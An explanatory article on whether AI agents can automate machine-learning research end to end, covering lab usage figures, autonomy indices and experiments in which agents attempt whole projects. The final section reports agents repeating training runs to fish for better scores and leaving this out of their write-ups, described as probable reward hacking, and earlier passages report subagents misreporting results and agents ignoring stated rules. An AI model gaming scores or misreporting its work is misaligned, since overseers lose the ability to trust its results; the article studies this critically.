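# Why task specification and output checking limit the automation of machine-learning research

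## What does it mean that AI automates the middle of research but not the ends?

Machine-learning research is the search for better ways to build, train and test AI models. In a typical project, researchers choose a question, such as whether cleaner training text produces a better model, then write code, train models, analyze the results and write them up. AI agents now do a growing part of this work. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and a web browser. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. End-to-end automation would mean that an AI system could take a project from choosing the question to producing a trustworthy result without human help. Many forecasters watch for that point because AI systems would then be speeding up their own development.

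One influential argument is that agents do only the middle of the work and leave the two ends to people. The first end is specification, which means stating a task, its constraints and its standard of success well enough for someone else to do it, as when writing a prompt. The other end is verification, which means determining whether an output is correct and does what the person wanted.

### Srinivasan's claim

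The argument in this form comes from Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and angel investor. His June 2025 note, reposted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Balaji on AI*, calls prompting and verifying "the new bottleneck on AI" because AI does tasks "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end". People have to tell the system what to do and check the result, so business spending moves to those two steps while AI speeds up the work between them. His longer essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, adds that current agents "can't set complex goals, or properly verify outputs". It also mentions the cost of system integration, which people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out, and describes a physical constraint. The AI does not gather context for itself, so people have to notice what is going on around them and type it in.

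Srinivasan was writing about business in general. The neighbouring points in his essay concern design jobs, drones, cryptocurrency and people's ability to check an image by eye with less effort than a wall of text. He offers the whole list as economically useful observations, without data. In the June note, he allows that "self-prompting, self-verifying" AI could make the claim out of date, and in the essay he says that someone may overcome the limits, though how to do so is an open research problem.

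By April 2026 he was putting the economic half more strongly. The theme of *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is that AI lowers the cost of creating things and raises the cost of verifying them. This goes beyond the 2025 version, because spending can shift towards verification even if each check costs the same as before, as long as everything else gets cheaper.

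There are at least three different claims in here, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

As a description of current tools, the argument is that today's agents need people to set the task and judge the result. An agent that reliably ran whole projects alone would refute it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey covering everything from generating ideas to publicising papers, supports the description. It reports that at many stages AI systems are better at producing research material than at establishing whether it is valid. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own researchers use agents, also supports it. OpenAI announced there that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By that definition, people still specify the work. People at the company also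 still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, but we can't tell from that alone whether agents would do this badly or whether OpenAI prefers to keep those decisions for people.

The argument can also be a prediction that researchers will spend more and more of their time stating tasks and checking results. Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a project takes ten hours: two to frame the question, six to code and run experiments, and two to check the outcome. If an agent cuts the six hours to one, the ends go from 40% of the work to 80%, even though they still take four hours. The same arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law, limits how much faster the whole project can go. OpenAI says more generally that the least automatable tasks will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. That would hold whichever tasks they turned out to be, and OpenAI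 names computing power as another limit. Srinivasan more specifically predicts that the remaining tasks will be stating the problem and checking the results.

The strongest version of this claim is that people will always be needed at the two ends of research, however good the models become. Srinivasan doesn't claim this, though others come close.

### A running example: the data filter

Suppose a team trains a small language model on text from the web. Someone on the team proposes discarding any page in which more than 30% of the lines are repeats, and the team asks an agent whether this filter improves the model. The agent writes the filter, trains one model on the original text and another on the filtered text, and tests both on a set of benchmark questions. By the next morning, it has produced a table of results and a draft paragraph. The model trained on filtered text scored 42.0% and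 the other scored 41.2%, and the agent concludes in the paragraph that the filter improves language-model training.

This project is invented, but people already run similar ones. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training time. Karpathy then found that the same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

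The middle of that project ran unattended for two days. The human researcher wrote a plain text file of instructions for the agent instead of the usual Python code. The trial on a larger model tested whether the gains held outside the setting in which the agent had found them, a check the five-minute loop could not provide.

Autoresearch can run overnight because its loop has a number to improve. This number is a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the actual goal. Autoresearch scores models after five minutes of training, in the hope that whatever helps there will also help in longer runs. In the data-filter project, the benchmark score is the proxy and a better model is the goal.

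Karpathy's loop is a well-specified task, meaning one with a fixed goal and an agreed, usually automatic, measure of success. The filter question is still open-ended, despite looking well specified, because deciding what would count as a good answer is part of the work. Someone has to decide what a model should be better at, and whether both models should train on the same amount of text, given that the filter has removed some of it.

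### Specification and verification inside the middle

A list of what AI researchers do helps show where the ends of research fall in practice. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET itself is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. Epoch wrote its own list because O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too broad for this purpose (the first task is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software), and partly because it distrusted existing measures of AI capability. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, but Epoch points out that fine-tuning a small model differs from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

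OpenAI has since classified its researchers' use of agents by the same six phases. The second column below follows OpenAI's short descriptions of the phases, and the other two columns apply each phase to the data filter.

| Phase | The work | What someone has to specify | What someone has to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | That this filter deserves the team's time and computing power | That the question is still worth pursuing |
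| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The rule, the model to compare against, the benchmark, the amount of text | That the comparison would answer the question |
| Build | Code and datasets | What to do with odd cases, such as song lyrics with a repeated chorus | That the code removes the pages the rule describes and no others |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | What a healthy run looks like and when to restart one | That both models trained under the same settings |
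| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | How large a difference would count as an improvement | That 0.8 points is more than luck |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Who will read the report and what they will use it for | That the text claims no more than the runs support |

Specification and verification both occur in every row, even Run, which sounds like pure execution. One of Epoch's subcategories of Run is monitoring, which involves watching training runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and restoring the run to a healthy trajectory. This is verification, and it happens in the middle of the research process. If one of the two filter runs crashes at night and the agent restarts it with different settings, the agent has changed the specification of the experiment, whether or not anyone asked it to.

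The middle of research includes smaller specification and checking tasks, and agents already handle many of them. An agent that writes a test for its filter code, reads the error message and fixes the fault has verified something. Srinivasan's statement that agents can't properly verify outputs is too sweeping if it covers this kind of checking. It is more plausible for the project as a whole, where someone has to ask whether this was the right question and whether to believe the answer.

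Epoch's rating scale makes nearly the same distinction. It scores each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects it along the way and approves the output. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. A 4 is roughly what Srinivasan means by middle-to-middle, and getting from 4 to 5 means removing the person from the ends. Epoch calls the scores subjective and warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list based on human workflows would miss.

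An automatic check in the middle of research can pass without showing that the experiment tested the intended claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, explains this by separating the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what a computer runs, such as a script or a formal theorem) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact but does not show whether the artefact matches the claim. In the data-filter project, the claim is that the filter improves training, the artefact is a particular pair of training runs with a scoring script, and the verdict is a gain of 0.8 points. If the script accidentally applied the filter to only a tenth of the text, the tool would still correctly report a gain of 0.8 points, but for a different experiment from the one the claim describes.

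### When checking costs more than producing

Handing over a task saves effort only if stating it and checking the result together take less effort than doing it, as they often do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, uses Sudoku as a standard example: the known general methods for solving a puzzle take exponentially longer as the grid grows, while checking a finished grid is quick. Obscure facts on the web are also harder to find than to check. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find answers, and only 18 to verify it.

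For other tasks, checking is no easier than doing the work. Checking a bare answer to a factual question from memory takes roughly the knowledge needed to answer it. In software security, checking can be harder, since writing a program that works may be easy while showing that it has no vulnerabilities can require a full audit. A checker can confirm a reported bug by looking in one place, but has to examine the whole program to confirm that it has no bugs.

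Research output contains both sorts of task, and its length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that an AI system can produce a data analysis within moments, while checking that it is reliable may mean reading the original sources, reproducing the result or running a new experiment. Even a short answer can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) goes further, claiming that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. This seems exaggerated as a general rule. It applies to a reviewer who has to vouch for everything in the script, but one who only wants to know whether the data filter drops the right pages can run it on fifty pages and look at the results.

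Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this comparison of costs into a case for something close to a lasting limit. For each task $i$, they write the cost to automate it and the cost to verify it as

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = w(S_{nm})\cdot\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

In the first formula, $\mathcal{H}_i$ measures how complex the task is, $K_C$ is the stock of computing power, and $A$ and $K_{IP}$ are public and proprietary knowledge. In the second, $t_{fb}(i)$ is the time until the true outcome is known, $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience, and $w$ is the checker's wage, which rises with experience. The feedback time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. For the data filter, it might be a day if the team wants to know whether the rule helps one small model, and months if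 the model is large.

Computing power appears in the first formula but not the second, so as it grows, automation gets cheaper while human checking does not. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to settle into a "sandwich" of human intent, machine execution and human verification, which is Srinivasan's picture expressed in equations.

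Part of this result follows from the model's definitions. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes automatic, as with a unit test (a small program that tests one piece of code). Verification then includes only what machines can't yet measure, so it necessarily stays with people. The researchers also expect the set of such tasks to shrink, because work that needs expert judgment today can be automated once its feedback becomes reliable data. Leaving computing power out of the second formula is a more important assumption. If AI systems could check work reliably, computing power would lower the cost of verification too. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI systems can, because models with the same blind spots would approve each other's mistakes.

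## Which parts of machine-learning research do AI systems already do?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, both publish figures on how much of their own research agents do. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *The jagged frontier*, extends the September figures into October. These internal records are worth interpreting because public tests are reaching their limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could handle at least 16 hours of work in tests by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and that this was near the most the tests could measure. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

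### How much the agents run

Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, including time from agents running in parallel and the subagents that other agents start. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours reaches that total, even if none of them produces anything useful.

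The value of researchers' AI usage at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between August and October, while running time less than doubled. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, when a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributes the increase partly to moves to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their scaffolds behave, so some of it is not extra work. The volume of text has grown even faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) in June 2026 as in November 2025. This does not mean that the researcher did 50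 times as much research.

The researchers seem to value the agents highly. When a survey asked 101 people at OpenAI a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

### What researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into Epoch's six phases. In January, code for experiments and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

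The growth in technical help from AI systems has changed how OpenAI researchers get support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Fewer researchers also posted in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they took their questions instead.

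Planning would have a small share in OpenAI's chart even if agents made many of the plans, because the chart counts tokens and a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out. For example, "Test the filter on a larger model next" is a planning decision that could occupy a team for a month. It takes about a dozen tokens, while the code to carry it out may take thousands.

Counting decisions avoids this problem. In a study of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt from the user led to around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. The study covered Claude Code users in general, so the result may not apply exactly to machine-learning researchers. Still, it is close to the division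 of labor that Srinivasan described, except that the agents made almost a third of the planning decisions.

### Who writes the code

Agents have taken over the building phase more visibly than any other. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure of about 80% for his company, which The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) calls striking but ambiguous. A share of code can include both whole programs that an agent wrote from one request and routine lines that an engineer would have typed in seconds.

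The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explains that such figures mislead because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Its author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

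Agents also change which jobs get done, which makes their share of the work harder to measure. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But without Claude, probably no one would have done the work, so counting those four years as labor saved would exaggerate the benefit. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog dismisses "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure for this reason.

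Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. When the goal is fixed, agents can do far better than people. Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Like Karpathy's overnight loop, this task is well specified. Anthropic supplies the goal, the timer and the checks, and Claude does the rest of the work.

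### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. The table shows how often they succeeded without human intervention, as EconoTimes reported. Inference and serving code is the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

| Delegated work | Period | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
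| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18, 2026 | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | August 1 to October 18, 2026 | 25% |

"Without intervention" covers only the time between the request and the result. A person still chose and described the task, and may have checked the output afterwards. Agents could score 100% on this measure while people still chose and described every task and checked the output. The share of these delegated tasks that can run unattended from request to result has doubled or nearly tripled since March.

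Some of the remaining tasks succeeded with human help. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Press coverage has sometimes missed this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presented the 25% for inference code as a 75% failure rate, although some of those tasks may well have succeeded after a correction. Interventions also differ in kind, though they are all counted the same way. A researcher who adds a forgotten detail is repairing the specification, while one who notices that the agent has measured the wrong thing is verifying the output.

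The 79% for monitoring fits poorly with the simple version of Srinivasan's argument, since watching a run for problems is a form of checking. Agents did it on their own about three times as often as they wrote working inference code, which is execution. But some features of monitoring make it easier. A run that diverges or crashes leaves clear traces, and if most runs are healthy, an agent can often be right by reporting that nothing is wrong. Monitoring would miss the data filter problem, in which the script cleans only a tenth of the text, because the training run itself would be healthy.

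OpenAI's success rates depend on which sessions it counts. For the September report, it used an AI agent to classify each session as a success or failure where it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of how the task turned out. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The excluded sessions probably aren't typical, either. Researchers can soon tell whether a program runs, but they may not know for months whether a data filter helps large models. Leaving out uncertain outcomes is reasonable if the aim is to measure clear successes, but it tends to remove the tasks that are hardest to verify. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November rates do not form a single series.

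Researchers also change which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices of task could each explain the improvement since March. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-coding tasks. If researchers delegate only these two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from a tenth to half lifts the overall rate from about 30% to 52%. Comparing tasks of similar length, as OpenAI does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same band. The success rate could also understate progress, because researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

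Claude's success rate at Anthropic is higher, even though the work seems harder. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on Anthropic's most open-ended category of tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic describes these tasks as problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In its example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two to three days.

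That is impressive, but only the method was open-ended. The engineer did not have to decide what would count as success, because the jobs had to stop crashing. This makes the task quite different from determining whether a filter produces a better language model.

Another Claude model judges these sessions. It counts a session as successful if Claude clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections. This is stricter than OpenAI's September rule in one way, since an unclear outcome does not seem to qualify. But a session can still count as a success if it contains a mistake that nobody noticed and corrected. If the researcher in the data-filter project accepted the table of results without seeing that the script had missed nine-tenths of the text, the judge might well record a success unless it found the error itself. A judge from the same family of models as the agent may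 miss the same errors. The gap between Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% does not show whose agents are better, because the two companies define and sort tasks differently.

### What it means for Claude to lead the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index that tries to cover all of the company's research and development, alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and where computing power goes. According to the index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

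"Led" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI. This is nearly the same as a 4 on Epoch's scale. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reports in *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) that more than 90% of the work was at or above a lower level, at which AI collaborates with people, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

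Claude's rise from under 1% to 26% partly reflects how tasks are classified. If an engineer used to give Claude detailed instructions for four steps and now gives one broad instruction, the task moves from "collaboration" to "leadership", even if Claude wrote almost all the code both times. The engineer does have less to specify, but the change is smaller than a 26-fold rise in Claude's contribution.

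Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so that a job that occupies many people counts for more than a trivial one. This is sensible, but the result depends on which hours are used. In the ten-hour project described earlier, framing takes two hours, coding and experiments take six, and checking takes two. If Claude now leads the coding and experiments, and a person spends only one hour supervising that work, Claude leads 60% of the project by the original hours but only 20% by the five hours that people now spend on it. An index based on current hours would tend to understate how much agents do, while one based on the old hours would leave out any new kinds of work that people had since taken up.

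Claude produces some of the ratings behind the index. If its ratings are too generous, the index will be too high, and if Anthropic switches to a newer rating model, the standard could change between two readings. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor measures like this one. The most direct test would be for them to compare Claude's ratings with those of the engineers who did the work.

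### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's definition of the automated research intern it announced in September only requires the system to handle well-defined tasks under human direction, but these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result, and that the claim depends heavily on the definition's qualifiers.

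An earlier account of the goal sounded more ambitious. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, based on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that could take on tasks of a few days independently. "Under human direction" is less demanding than "independently", although an intern working alone for three days on a task someone else chose could fit either description. The definition also uses "can" without setting a success rate, so a system that sometimes fails could meet it. Tasks of a few days are longer than the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed unaided 35% of the time in October.

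In the data-filter example, a research intern in OpenAI's sense would take the team's rule and comparison, write the code, train the models and report the scores. A system that automated the research end to end would also have to decide that repetitive pages were worth studying, choose a comparison that could answer the question, and establish whether a gain of 0.8 points was real before anyone relied on it. OpenAI separately aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company's researchers have complained in interviews about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", though they credit Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping produce some of the ideas behind a recent model.

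## What happens when an AI system is given a whole research project?

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic cover tasks that a person chose and explained, with results that a person could inspect. In more demanding tests, several research teams gave an AI system a broad subject or an open question, left it to produce a paper or a new method, and judged the result. The agents usually got the code to run. Checking whether the research was good took more effort, and the tests differ most in who checked and how closely.

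### A paper that passed peer review

The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with researchers at several universities. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe a version that needs only a broad subject from its user and then works through four steps:

1. OpenAI's model o3 proposes ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan of experiments. The system searches the academic literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
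2. Claude Sonnet 4 writes code for the experiments and runs it. If a version crashes, the system tries to repair it, and if it works, the system tries to improve it. Versions multiply like the branches of a tree as the system gets a basic experiment working, tunes its settings, runs the main tests, and finally removes parts of the method to see which of them matter. After each of these stages, a model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next.
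3. The system writes up its notes and graphs as a conference paper and searches for related work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The system takes between several hours and a little over 15 hours to produce one paper. In principle, it covers both task specification and output checking, the two ends of the process Srinivasan describes, because it frames its own question within the subject and a model judges the result.

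To see how human reviewers would judge the system's work, the team submitted three papers it had written to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with a lower bar for acceptance, and this one invited interesting negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold, and the other two fell short. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start.

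The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, and The AI Scientist had one of its three accepted. Researchers on the team also reviewed the papers and thought that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. They say the system's common faults include naive ideas, code that implements the main idea incorrectly, and inaccurate citations.

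People also did more of the work than "end-to-end" suggests. Team members picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers by checking whether the idea suited the workshop, the code correctly implemented it and the formatting was right. They didn't edit the papers, and Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three, among others and at a greater total cost. Someone would still have had to find those three, though. The experiment also relied on people to check that the code implemented the idea, which is the step that would catch a data filter applied to only a tenth of the text.

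Peer review is noisy even when only humans are involved. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It also notes that NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. A reviewer of the data-filter paper could not easily learn that the script had missed most of the pages.

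Noise matters more when papers take little effort to produce, because a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, ten such papers will bring at least one acceptance about 89% of the time. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all three submissions and trying no other venue. Another system, Zochi, from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted one of its papers. But people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers, and we can't estimate from a single acceptance how often the system fails.

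### Asking the people who had studied the question

To get graders who would be hard to fool, Kirgis and colleagues found two teams whose papers were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, then asked the original authors, who had spent months on the problem, to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without being able to look up their findings.

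One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when changes in the incoming data made the predictions less accurate, and stay silent when the changes were harmless.

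The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It could start subagents and consult several AI reviewing tools. The human authors framed the questions without hinting at promising approaches, so the test covered everything after the choice of question.

The authors rated the paper on personality 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the paper on the alarm 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the first, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy.

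The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers patched. The researchers intervened twice more, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

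The agents also checked some of their own work well. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the finding about the alarm, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. In the personality project, it ran a fair comparison with a rival method and dropped its headline claim when the results didn't support it. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

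### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The most damaging was poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents' opening ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated a weak negative result as a finding. This is a failure of verification, though it came in the first hours of the project. An agent that can't tell whether an experiment was strong enough to rule out an idea will discard good ideas along with bad ones.

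The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the claims were defensible but dull. Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." A human researcher might have rewritten the specification partway through, by looking for a stronger experiment or a different way to frame the question, but the agents rarely tried to.

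The agents also did not start over. In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours. It never changed direction after that, although it had more than four days left. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but it seldom used subagents this way.

The other two failures look like ordinary lapses in execution. First, the agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and it finished with nearly two-thirds of its model budget unspent. Second, the agents drifted from their instructions over several days. They acknowledged the rules on how long to explore and then ignored them, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

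A page limit is about the easiest kind of requirement to state and check. The researchers had stated it, and a simple script could have enforced it. So some of the problems arose in the middle of the project, in work that Srinivasan's argument treats as the easy part. The more serious failures concerned the question and the evidence, which belong to task specification and output checking, but they occurred throughout the six days. A person who only wrote a good prompt on the first day and read the paper on the last would have been too late to prevent them.

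The evidence is thin in some respects. The study covered only two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have favored their own approach. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. The agents may also have leaned towards weak negative results because they had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. It would help to know how a capable human researcher would score after six days on the same question.

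These biases would matter more if the scores had been close to the threshold. Nguyen's main criticism is that a few failed attempts don't prove an approach impossible, and that doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. More time might not have helped much. The agents left most of their model budgets unspent, and the reviewers complained more about which experiments the agents chose than about how many they ran.

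Most of the collaborators thought a better scaffold might help. The researchers tried to build one by showing Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and did not fix the main problems. They then repeated the alarm project with a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Sol found a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Like Opus, though, Sol made no new contribution and ran experiments too small to settle the question. It also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite way from Opus, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

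### Competing with a human invention

Expert grading is slow, and experts can disagree. Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids this by asking for a method whose benefits researchers can measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch asked agents to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one specialized AI chip.

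The task is only partly specified, even though the final score is computed automatically. The agent still has to decide which ideas to try, and a higher score counts only if a new technique produced it.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements. Sol also seems to have copied its technique from earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

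Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary a little between runs by chance, so the best score from several runs tends to overstate how well a method works. In the data-filter project, the equivalent would be training the filtered model ten times and the other model once, then reporting the highest filtered score. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained the new techniques at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

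Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the goal the score stands for. They leave open how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check each of the agents' results before relying on it.

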